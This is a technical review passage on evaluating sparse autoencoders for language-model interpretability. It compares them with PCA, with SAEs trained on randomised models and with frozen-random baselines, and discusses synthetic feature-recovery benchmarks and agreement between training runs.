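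The very low k = 1 scores for iSAE probably come from the scoring method. An iSAE unit, like a principal component, can be positive or negative, and its positive and negative values may represent different things. The k = 1 score takes the absolute value, which treats them as the same. With five units, the logistic regression uses the signs, and the score on CLIP rises from 0.24 to 0.50. A test of PCA that used absolute values would have the same flaw.

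This experiment compares ways of training a sparse dictionary and doesn't include neurons or principal components. Choi and colleagues tried a design that starts from K-means centroids, but left it out because they couldn't get stable results. These comparisons therefore leave largely untested how well a single centroid of a language model's activations detects concepts.

### Agreement between training runs

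A unit that appears in only one training run may depend more on its random starting weights than on the model. To measure this, Choi and colleagues matched directions from two runs one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total cosine similarity. They also calculated the correlation between the paired units' outputs.

Across four vision and language models, three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity, ConSDL averaged 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for outputs. TopK scored 0.73 for directions and 0.69 for outputs. MP-SAE scored 0.82 for directions but only 0.49 for outputs.

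Duplicate directions can inflate agreement between runs, because several copies of one direction are easy to pair with copies from another run. Without its penalty on similar directions, ConSDL scored 0.85 on CLIP instead of 0.78, but 5,564 of its 12,288 directions were duplicates, compared with one when the penalty was used.

Sparse coding alone worked badly on Pythia-160M. It left 9,767 directions that were never active, and agreement was 0.29. Recalculating the output sizes made every direction active and raised agreement to 0.84, so ConSDL's success depends on its additions to the classical method.

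On artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more between runs also tended to be closer to the true directions (correlation 0.90). But agreement doesn't prove that units match concepts, because PCA would produce the same components every time on the same data, whatever they represented. In the vision tests, ConSDL had by far the highest agreement on CLIP, but it led the next-best single units by only 0.03.

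ConSDL also needs much more computation. With 12,288 directions on Pythia-160M, it took about 10 times as long to train per token as TopK and about 22 times as long to produce a code. The largest model in the study had 162 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the gains in agreement extend to models with billions of parameters.

### More units to choose from

Scoring on new examples removes the effect of luck, but a larger dictionary may still contain a better unit. PCA cannot match an SAE in size. On Gemma-2-2B, PCA gives at most 2,304 components, while the largest SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained had about 65,000 latents, 28 times as many.

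Larger dictionaries can also make the best unit worse, because a broad latent may split into several narrow ones that each miss part of the concept. On CLIP, Choi and colleagues found one golden-retriever direction in a ConSDL dictionary of 3,072. In a dictionary of 12,288, six directions corresponded to it, covering features such as fur, tails and puppies.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them but miss an arbitrary 5%, on which other latents fire instead. In SAEBench, absorption got worse in larger dictionaries for every SAE design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

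These effects seem to roughly cancel out in tests of single units. For TopK SAEs, quadrupling the dictionary size raised the k = 1 score from 0.45 to 0.46 on CLIP and left it at 0.43 on DINOv2. On the language tasks, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.72 for Pythia-160M and from 0.72 to 0.75 for GPT-2 Small. The larger dictionaries also had four times as many active latents, which may account for some of the gain. Karvonen and colleagues found that probing scores varied little between dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

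Unequal size is unlikely to explain most of the SAEs' lead in SAEBench, since the smallest dictionaries had less than twice as many units as PCA. An SAE with exactly 2,304 latents would test this directly. Leask and colleagues and Choi and colleagues control for size, but only between sparse dictionaries. Description scores depend less on dictionary size when researchers average over units instead of picking the best one.

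In the neutrino study, the SAE had four times as many latents as PCA had components. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues repeated the search for a clean-event latent with half and twice as many latents, and with different levels of sparsity. Every dictionary contained a clean-event latent that passed their controls, with AUCs from 0.84 to 0.99. Finding one therefore did not depend on a single dictionary size, but the lowest AUC was no better than the principal component's 0.846.

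## Sparse autoencoders trained on randomised language models

The comparisons of SAEs with neurons and principal components all used activations from a trained model. They can show that an SAE finds better units than another method, but not that the units reflect anything the model learned. Text is itself structured, so an SAE might find tidy units even in a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on language models with random weights and scoring them in the usual way. In many settings, the scores were close to those for trained models.

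### Removing the training from the model

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained a separate TopK SAE on the residual stream at each layer they studied, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE kept 32 latents active and had 64 latents for every number in the activation, which comes to 262,144 latents in the largest model, where activations have 4,096 numbers.

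A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which the layers then process. Researchers can randomise the embeddings, the layers or both, and this choice determines what the baseline tests.

| Version | Layer weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Original initialisation | Random values from before training began | Random values from before training began |
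| Re-randomised | New random values with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | New random values, matched in the same way |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | New random values, matched in the same way | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

A model's original initialisation differs from the trained model in both the size and the arrangement of its weights. Re-randomising the weights to match the trained mean and variance leaves arrangement as the main difference. This mattered for some measurements. In the larger models, the total size of the active latents was closer to the trained model's after re-randomisation than at the original initialisation. Keeping the trained embeddings also preserves whatever the model learned about individual words, such as which ones are similar.

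In the first three random versions, a word such as "papers" has the same embedding wherever it appears, even if that embedding is random. In the noise control, "papers" gets a different vector each time, so the activations contain no information about which words are in the text.

### Scoring a latent by its description

Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. As in the comparisons with neurons and principal components, a second language model (here Llama 3.1 70B) described each latent and then predicted from the description where it would fire. There are several versions of this test:

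- In simulation, the language model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
- In detection, it judges whether a passage contains any token that activates the latent.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on tokens that activate the latent.

Suppose the description is "the word 'papers'". In fuzzing, a passage with "papers" marked should get a yes, and one with "graded" marked should get a no. Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing, which takes much less computation than simulation and correlates with it, and reported the AUC. SAEBench uses a version of detection. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets it out, the score for M passages is

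(1/M) Σ_m 1[ŷ_m = y_m]

where y_m is 1 if the latent fires in passage m and 0 if it does not, ŷ_m is the prediction, and the bracket equals 1 when the two agree. The score is therefore the share of correct predictions.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* objects that such scores mix the quality of the description with the interpretability of the latent, so a clear latent can get a low score because the language model described it badly. Removing the description would fix that problem, but it would not help distinguish a trained model from a randomised one, because a latent for a single word is also easy to recognise from examples.

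### Similar scores with and without training

In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained model and the three random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random versions scored relatively low at the smallest model size, but the gap narrowed in larger models. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. The SAEs also reconstructed activations from the random models about as well as those from the trained one, by several common measures.

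The low score on the noise control shows that the procedure does not give every SAE a high score. However, this control keeps the trained weights and removes the information about the text, so it cannot show whether the score depends on training. The three random versions test that, and the score mostly did not distinguish them from the trained model.

Heap and colleagues found the same result when they repeated parts of the experiment with ten times as much training data, with dictionaries between 16 and 128 times the size of the activation, and with five random seeds for Pythia-70M. On Pythia-1B they also trained a very small SAE, with twice as many latents as the activation had dimensions and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its latents got similar description scores. The score can therefore fail to distinguish a poor SAE from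 a better one, as well as an untrained model from a trained one.

One common measure of SAE quality is how much worse the model predicts when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. This measure does depend on what the model learned, but a random model cannot provide a useful baseline for it because such a model predicts very badly with or without the replacement.

These are averages over randomly chosen latents, whereas the best-unit scores of 2012 came from searching for one concept. If an SAE with 262,144 latents had a single latent for French, a random sample of 100 would include it about once in 2,600 tries. The experiment shows that the typical latent in a random model can be as easy to describe as the typical latent in a trained one, but not that the random model has an equally good latent for French or any other concept chosen in advance.

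### Why one word is enough

A language model with random weights still processes the same word in the same way each time, apart from the effects of context. Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so part of the original embedding, which identifies the word, can reach the last layer.

Random embeddings are also easy to tell apart. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/64. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with 262,144 latents has enough for five per token. Most words are rare, so a latent that fires on one of them is inactive nearly all the time, and the sparsity limit favours such latents.

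Heap and colleagues give a more general argument. If an activation is 3a + 2b, where a and b are directions for two concepts, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives 3(Wa) + 2(Wb). The directions change, but the same two amounts are still there for an SAE to find. This can fail if W maps different directions onto the same one, and the argument doesn't cover the nonlinear steps between layers.

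Heap and colleagues tested a nonlinear case with artificial data. They built 256-dimensional vectors, each combining about five of 512 known directions, passed them through a small random network, and trained SAEs on both the inputs and the outputs. For comparison, they did the same with random noise. On the inputs, the SAEs needed much sparser codes for the structured data than for the noise to reach the same reconstruction quality. On the outputs, most of this difference disappeared, apparently because the network had made even the noise easier to represent sparsely. A random network may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. They leave open which effect is larger in a full language model.

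Sparse structure created from noise might explain a good reconstruction score, but not a good description score, because a language model can predict a latent's activity from the text only if the activations depend on the text.

The example latents that Heap and colleagues publish fit this account. At layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B with its original initialisation, one latent fires on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. After re-randomisation, a latent at layer 20 fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Both latents respond to the word's spelling regardless of its meaning. The SAE is detecting real information, since even a random network carries information about its input words, but a high score is not evidence that the model has learned something.

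### Counting the words behind a latent

To separate latents for single words from more general ones, Heap and colleagues measured token entropy. They took the passages that most activated a latent and added up its activation on each distinct token. If p_t is the share of the total that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

with the base-2 logarithm giving the answer in bits. Take the "trainers" latent and a latent from layer 8 of the trained model, whose description covers economic development, growth and business. Suppose their totals were as follows.

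| Latent | Total activation on each token | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trainers" | trainers 120 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Economic development | Development 60, Authority 30, growth 30 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.5 bits |

A latent that fired equally on eight tokens would have an entropy of 3 bits.

In the trained models, average token entropy rose from layer to layer, so latents became less tied to single tokens. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. The description scores had not shown this difference.

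The noise control had the highest and steadiest entropy, but its latents fired on arbitrary collections of words that no description could capture. Because high entropy alone is therefore not a sign of learning, Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against description score for individual latents in Pythia-6.9B. In the random models, latents that fired on more words tended to have worse descriptions. The trained model also had latents that fired on many words and still matched their descriptions. High entropy together with a high description score is better evidence of learning than either measure alone.

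Token entropy can still misjudge individual latents. "Security" and "security" are different tokens, so a latent that fires equally on both has an entropy of 1 bit without representing anything more abstract than a word. A latent that fires on "the" only in mathematical writing has an entropy of zero, even though it depends on context. Bricken and colleagues found many latents of this kind in a trained model. Comparing each latent with a search for its most frequent token would separate these cases, because the search would find every "the" while the latent would fire on only some.

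### One layer, two kinds of score

Bricken and colleagues had already run a random-model control in 2023 on a single-layer transformer. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the layer's 512 neurons. Many of the latents fired on one token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical typesetting, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for them.

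Heap and colleagues cite this as a case in which description scores distinguished trained from random models, but the median score for predicting activations was higher in the shuffled model than in the trained one. This was because the shuffled model had more single-token latents, which were easier to predict. The trained model scored higher only among the remaining latents, where the shuffled model's latents did about as badly as ordinary neurons.

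In a different test, Bricken and colleagues asked a language model to use the same descriptions to predict which output tokens a latent would make more likely. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, which is chance, for the shuffled one. An SAE's training does not use the weights that follow the layer, so agreement between what activates a latent and what it promotes must come from the language model. Human ratings also favoured the trained model, but the rating scheme gave points for sensible effects on the output, which shuffled weights could hardly produce.

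### Concepts that one token cannot reveal

Board games allow a stricter test because researchers can list the concepts in advance and compute the correct labels. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two eight-layer transformers, one trained only on lists of chess moves and the other only on lists of Othello moves. Each concept was a piece on a square, such as "a white knight on f3", which gives 768 concepts for chess and 128 for Othello.

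The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth layer and used two scores.

- Coverage is a best-unit score. For each concept, it takes the highest F1 that any latent achieves, with a threshold between 0% and 90% of the latent's maximum, and then averages over the concepts.
- Reconstruction uses latents that identify a concept with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games. When one fires in another 1,000 games, the method puts the corresponding piece on the board, and the score is the F1 of the resulting board.

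| Score | SAE on the random model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Training made a large difference on every score. The Othello coverage of 0.27 is also less impressive than it looks, because a detector can get an F1 above zero without detecting anything. If a concept holds in a quarter of positions, always answering "yes" gives a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.4.

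Latents for single tokens could explain the F1 score of 0.08. Each Othello token represents the square where a player has just placed a disc, so a single-token latent identifies only one disc. On a board with N discs, that gives an F1 of 2/(N + 1). The average over a full game, in which N grows from 5 to 64, is about 0.08. The match could be a coincidence, but it shows that information about single tokens is enough for a random model to reach that score.

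Both scores concern individual latents. Karvonen and colleagues give no separate probe results for the random models, so those models' activations may contain more information about the board than any single latent shows. Similarly, a layer of random image features can work well together even when each unit is poor alone.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, ran a similar test on a protein language model, which treats each amino acid in a protein's chain as a token. They trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on ESM-2-8M, which has 8 million parameters, and on a copy with shuffled weights. They compared the latents with 433 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts annotate protein features such as binding sites and functional regions.

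Simon and Zou adapted F1 because a latent may fire on only one or two positions in a region hundreds of amino acids long. Precision is the share of amino acids the latent fires on that lie in the right kind of region, but recall is the share of those regions in which it fires at least once. A latent that fired on every glycine, a common amino acid, would fire in nearly every region and have a recall close to 1. If only 3% of glycines were in the right kind of region, its F1 would still be 0.06. Simon and Zou counted a match when F1 exceeded 0.5 both on the proteins used to find it and on a separate set. Even with perfect recall, this requires a precision above one third.

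The trained model had up to 2,548 matching latents per layer. The shuffled model had none, though it did have hundreds of latents that closely tracked individual amino acids. Tuning used 20 SAEs per layer for the trained model and six for the shuffled one, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference in matching latents.

Simon and Zou also had a language model describe 1,200 latents from the trained model and predict their activity. The accuracy of these predictions correlated at only 0.11 with how well the latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept. One reason is that fewer than 20% of latents matched any annotation, so many had a good description but no label. Even so, a description score cannot replace a test of whether a latent detects a known concept.

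### Data, model size or metric

The four studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Model | Tokens | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters | Words and parts of words | Does a description predict where a latent fires? |
| Bricken and colleagues | One layer | Words and parts of words | Does a description predict where a latent fires and what it promotes? |
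| Karvonen and colleagues | Eight layers | Game moves | Does a latent match a piece on the board? |
| Simon and Zou | 8 million parameters | Amino acids | Does a latent match a biological annotation? |

Heap and colleagues attribute the board-game result to the data. Useful concepts in language are often rare and tied to particular words, but a useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) supports part of this argument. It found that far more latents were active at once in an Othello model than is usual in language models. In some late layers the count was close to 128, which was also the number of dimensions in the model's activations. Such data should contain less sparsity for a random network to pass on.

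The metric probably matters more, because changing it alone can reverse the result. With the same shuffled protein model, data and SAEs, hundreds of latents were successful when the concepts were amino acids, and none were when the concepts were biological features. The result also depended on the metric in the one-layer transformer, where the shuffled model did better at predicting activations but worse at predicting effects on the output. A score separates trained from random models when it measures something that a single token does not reveal.

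Results on images are similar. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares metrics using labelled photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Scores based on matching latents to the labels fell sharply when random activations replaced real ones. This test is easier to pass than a comparison with a random network, though, because random activations, like the noise control, need not contain any information about the input.

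The effect of model size is hard to separate from other differences between the studies. The gap in description scores between trained and randomised models narrowed as Pythia models got larger, and the studies that found clear differences all used small models. None of those studies tested whether an SAE trained on a random model with billions of parameters has latents that match concepts that depend on context. Random attention layers mix information between words, so a very large dictionary might contain a few such latents by chance, and only a search using labelled data would find them.

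### Choosing what to randomise

Randomising all the weights removes everything the model learned, so a better score for the trained model does not show which part of the training was responsible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists narrower alternatives, including re-initialising one block of layers, using a partly trained copy, and applying a random rotation to the activations. Re-initialising a block tests whether that block contributed to a latent. A series of partly trained copies would show when the latent appeared, and whether it did so before or after the model improved at a related task.

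Rotating a model's activations mixes the neurons while preserving every distance and angle, so a neuron that detects French will usually stop doing so. This makes a rotated model a good baseline for the claim that individual neurons have special meaning. It is not a useful baseline for SAEs, because rotating an SAE's encoder and decoder to match produces exactly the same latents as before. An SAE should therefore score the same on the rotated model as on the original, however much the model has learned.

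## Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model, which tests whether latents reflect anything the model learned but does not show how much the SAE's own training contributes. To find out, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and held part of the SAE at or near its random starting values. They posted the results in February 2026 and revised the paper in November.

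In the headline figures, the best partly random SAE on each test scored close to the fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on single-latent probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single partly random SAE did this well on all three tests.

### Three ways to freeze an SAE

Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of each SAE.

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random values, and the encoder learns freely.
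- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay at their random values. The SAE still learns its decoder and the level at which latents start to fire.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder learns freely.

The activations came from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens of web text, with the same data order and settings for every version. The two main designs were BatchTopK and JumpReLU, in which every latent learns its own firing threshold. The average number of active latents (L0) ranged from 80 to 320.

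The researchers tried two kinds of random direction and reported whichever worked better for each baseline. For the soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder, every direction was equally likely. For the frozen decoder, they drew directions from a normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as the real activations. These directions tend to point where the activations vary most, so this baseline uses some information from the data, as dictionaries of random image patches do. With BatchTopK at layer 12, switching the frozen decoder to uniformly random directions lowered its one-latent probing accuracy from 69.2% to 66.9%.

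### Scores for each baseline

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that an SAE's reconstruction captures. For JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma, it was 0.85 for the fully trained SAE, 0.79 for the soft-frozen decoder, 0.58 for the frozen decoder and 0.60 for the frozen encoder.

The probing test is the one from SAEBench described earlier. The causal-editing test, RAVEL, checks whether editing latents can change one fact without disturbing others. Researchers run the model on "Paris" and "Tokyo", then train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

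The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs at the same layer and L0.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.64 |

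The frozen decoder produced the headline probing score, but it did little better at editing than making no edit. The headline editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which trailed the trained SAE on probing by 6.2 points with one latent and 12.6 points with five.

The main description score also comes from the soft-frozen decoder. GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and tested each description on 100 passages. Half of the passages activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some of the frozen SAEs' latents still had clear descriptions, such as names of sports teams or words expressing kindness.

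Probing results varied with L0, layer and model. At an L0 of 225, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and its frozen-decoder version both scored 0.70 at layer 12, and the frozen-encoder version scored 0.65. At layer 19, the fully trained JumpReLU SAE scored 81.3%, 7.7 points above its best baseline. On Llama, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE came within 1.4 points of the fully trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained SAEs' leads over the baselines were statistically significant. The leads were significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. If the trained SAEs and the baselines were equally good, about three of the 60 probing and editing comparisons would be significant by chance, so 41 is strong evidence that the baselines usually do worse. The other 19 comparisons don't show that the baselines are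 as good, because three runs per SAE give the test little power to detect real differences. For example, the trained BatchTopK SAE led the frozen decoder by 2.9 points in probing at layer 12, but the lead needed to be about four points to be significant.

The editing results from layer 19 and from Llama are weak evidence about the effect of training, because even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, close to the score for making no edit. At layer 12, where editing worked, the SAEs with a frozen decoder or a frozen encoder scored well below the fully trained SAE, and the one with a soft-frozen decoder matched it.

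### The half of the SAE that each test uses

Probing and description tests depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, so changing the decoder does not affect their results. Chanin confirmed this with a published 16,384-latent SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Shuffling the decoder gave each latent another latent's direction without changing when it fired. Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights and the same average number of active latents.

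| SAE | Probing, five latents | Descriptions | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 85.8% | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Trained, with its decoder shuffled | 85.7% | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights throughout | 74.4% | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling had no measurable effect on probing or descriptions, but it ruined causal editing. This helps explain why the SAE with a frozen decoder did well at probing and badly at editing. Its encoder is fully trained, so all its detectors are learned. Its 69.2% result is evidence that an SAE can learn useful detectors without learning useful decoder directions, but not that random units detect concepts.

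The frozen encoder is the closest equivalent of the untrained network in the 2012 face experiment. Each of its detectors is a random weighted sum followed by a threshold. Korznikov and colleagues take 50% as the probing score for guessing, and one failed run that explained none of the variance scored exactly 50%. The trained SAE beats guessing by 22.1 points and the frozen encoder by 13.8 points, or 62% as much. In the 2012 experiment, the untrained network achieved only 13% of the trained network's gain on faces.

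The difference doesn't mean that training matters less for SAEs than it did for the face network, because the 2012 random network received pixels, whereas the frozen encoder receives activations from a trained language model, which may already separate the concepts well. The frozen encoder's score is also close to the 65% that SAEBench reported for the residual stream's own channels without an SAE, so a random direction in this space detects concepts about as well as one of those channels.

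Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to chance alignment between concepts and a few of the many latents, but this is probably only part of the reason. In the earlier example of two clouds of points, the best of 73,728 random units would reach only about 57% if the points had Gemma's 2,304 dimensions instead of 400. The frozen encoder may do better because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and because averaging over a text's tokens reduces noise.

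### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√2,304, or about 0.02. For any particular concept direction, the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09. A decoder frozen at uniformly random directions cannot match the concept more closely than that.

A soft-frozen direction can move much closer. It has to keep a cosine of τ = 0.8 with its start, but the rest of its length can point anywhere at right angles to the start. If the start has a cosine of c with the concept, the highest cosine that training can reach is

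τc + √(1 − τ²) √(1 − c²)

A latent that starts at right angles to the concept can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The latent that starts closest can reach about 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 1, or 0.67. Any latent can therefore reach about 0.6, roughly 30 times the typical cosine between random directions.

Korznikov and colleagues interpret the geometry differently. They calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen latent could reach a given concept direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the SAE must succeed through very small adjustments to random directions. The calculation rules out an exact match, but a direction can be useful without matching exactly, and the permitted movement of up to 37 degrees isn't small. The soft-frozen decoder is better understood as partly trained than as random.

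They chose 0.8 after following the training of a JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of training, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions were still close to their initial values. They call this pattern, in which an SAE achieves most of its reconstruction quality before its directions have moved far, lazy training.

Tighter limits show which scores depend on this movement. The table lists the results under these limits for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, along with the highest cosine from the formula above. The last row uses uniformly random directions.

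| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a concept | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.85 | 72.1% | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 65.9% | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 63.9% | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 63.7% | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.09 | 0.43 | 66.9% | 0.56 |

Editing scores fall only slightly as the decoder is restricted more tightly, then drop sharply when it is completely frozen. Letting the decoder move a little seems to be enough, perhaps because the trained mask can combine many imperfect latents. Probing scores show no steady trend among the restricted SAEs, as expected, because probing doesn't use the decoder.

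Switching off one latent at a time avoids the mask. But *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) found that comparisons made this way can reverse depending on whether special tokens are excluded and whether the effect is divided by the size of the intervention. The results also depend on the token used. Researchers usually measure a latent where it fires most strongly, but that token differs between SAEs. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, two of them soft-frozen. On Gemma-2-2B, any two of them had the same strongest token for only 13.9% of latents. For 93 latents that fired at common tokens in all six SAEs, differences between the SAEs in each latent's effect accounted for 7.6% of the variance when Noël measured each SAE at its own token. This fell to about zero when all six were measured at the same tokens, so for these latents soft-freezing hardly changed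 which ones mattered most.

### Testing SAEs on known features

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions f_i in 100 dimensions and generated each activation as

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where b_i is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and c_i is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine with some decoder direction exceeded 0.8. With 3,200 random directions the closest would typically reach only about 0.35, so luck cannot explain the recoveries.

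When some features were much more frequent than others, as seems to be true in language models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining around 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43% of the features. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered three of the 3,200 features.

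The uneven frequency of the features partly explains the gap between 9% and 71%. Feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 examples to 1 in 16, and the SAEs recovered mainly the most frequent features. With that distribution, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity. The SAEs had therefore found many of the features that mattered most for reconstruction but missed nearly all the rare ones, which is a serious failure for anyone looking for a rare concept.

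TopK's success when the features were equally frequent shows that the data contained enough information to recover them, so the other designs failed because of how they learned. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to the simplicity of the data, because frozen versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained version on Gemma. This doesn't settle the matter, because they also argue that the tests used on Gemma cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features.

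*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic artificial test, which Chanin later used to check sparse probing. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real models also contain more features than an SAE has latents.

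Each latent acts as a detector for the feature its decoder direction matches best. The SAEs learned good detectors without labels, and the best design, Matryoshka, had an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels did better, averaging 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The SAEs look much better on F1 than on recovery, which was 7 to 9%, partly because features without a matching latent don't lower the F1 score.

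The features in SynthSAEBench also interfere with one another less than those in the 100-dimensional test. A detector for one feature picks up noise from the other active features because their directions are not exactly at right angles to its own. A typical active feature stands out from this noise by nearly 5 standard deviations in SynthSAEBench, compared with about 2 in the 100-dimensional test.

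Here too, good reconstruction did not guarantee good feature recovery. SAEs based on matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor detectors, while Matryoshka SAEs had the opposite pattern. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, the matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data better but recovered the features worse. These SAEs appeared to reduce the error by using accidental overlaps between features.

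Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and again found TopK best at recovery. With 100 active latents, the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, however, had found Matryoshka best at recovery. The two studies used different measures and training settings, so a ranking of SAE designs on artificial data may not hold under other measures or settings.

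### Agreement between training runs

In the February version of the frozen-baseline paper, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In their revised abstract, they conclude instead that current metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and they describe the work as "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". For new SAE designs, they recommend training all three frozen baselines on the same data with several seeds and reporting the gap on each metric separately.

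Agreement between training runs is another kind of evidence. Researchers usually measure it as Choi and colleagues did, by pairing the decoder directions of two SAEs one to one. Random dictionaries also agree to some extent, because the matching selects the closest pairs. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest match for a given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, compared with about 0.09 for 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions. An average similarity of 0.3 would be no better than chance in the first case and well above it in the second. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, compares the agreement between its SAEs with the agreement between two random dictionaries of the same size.

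*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited training, two SAEs can appear to have converged, judging by their low reconstruction error, while their decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of the random level. At that point they share almost no directions. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement in when the latents fired improved more slowly.

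The amount of training data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close match in the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. One-latent probing scores hardly changed between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and SAEs trained on the smaller samples sometimes scored higher. Two SAEs can thus have equally good detectors for a concept even if few of their latents match.

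Agreement between SAEs from different training runs depends on what the language model has learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a randomised copy, and finds that agreement between runs clearly separates the two. Description scores often failed to make this distinction in the experiments of Heap and colleagues. The features that differ between runs also tend to lie in groups of directions that recur, so two SAEs may divide the same information into latents differently.

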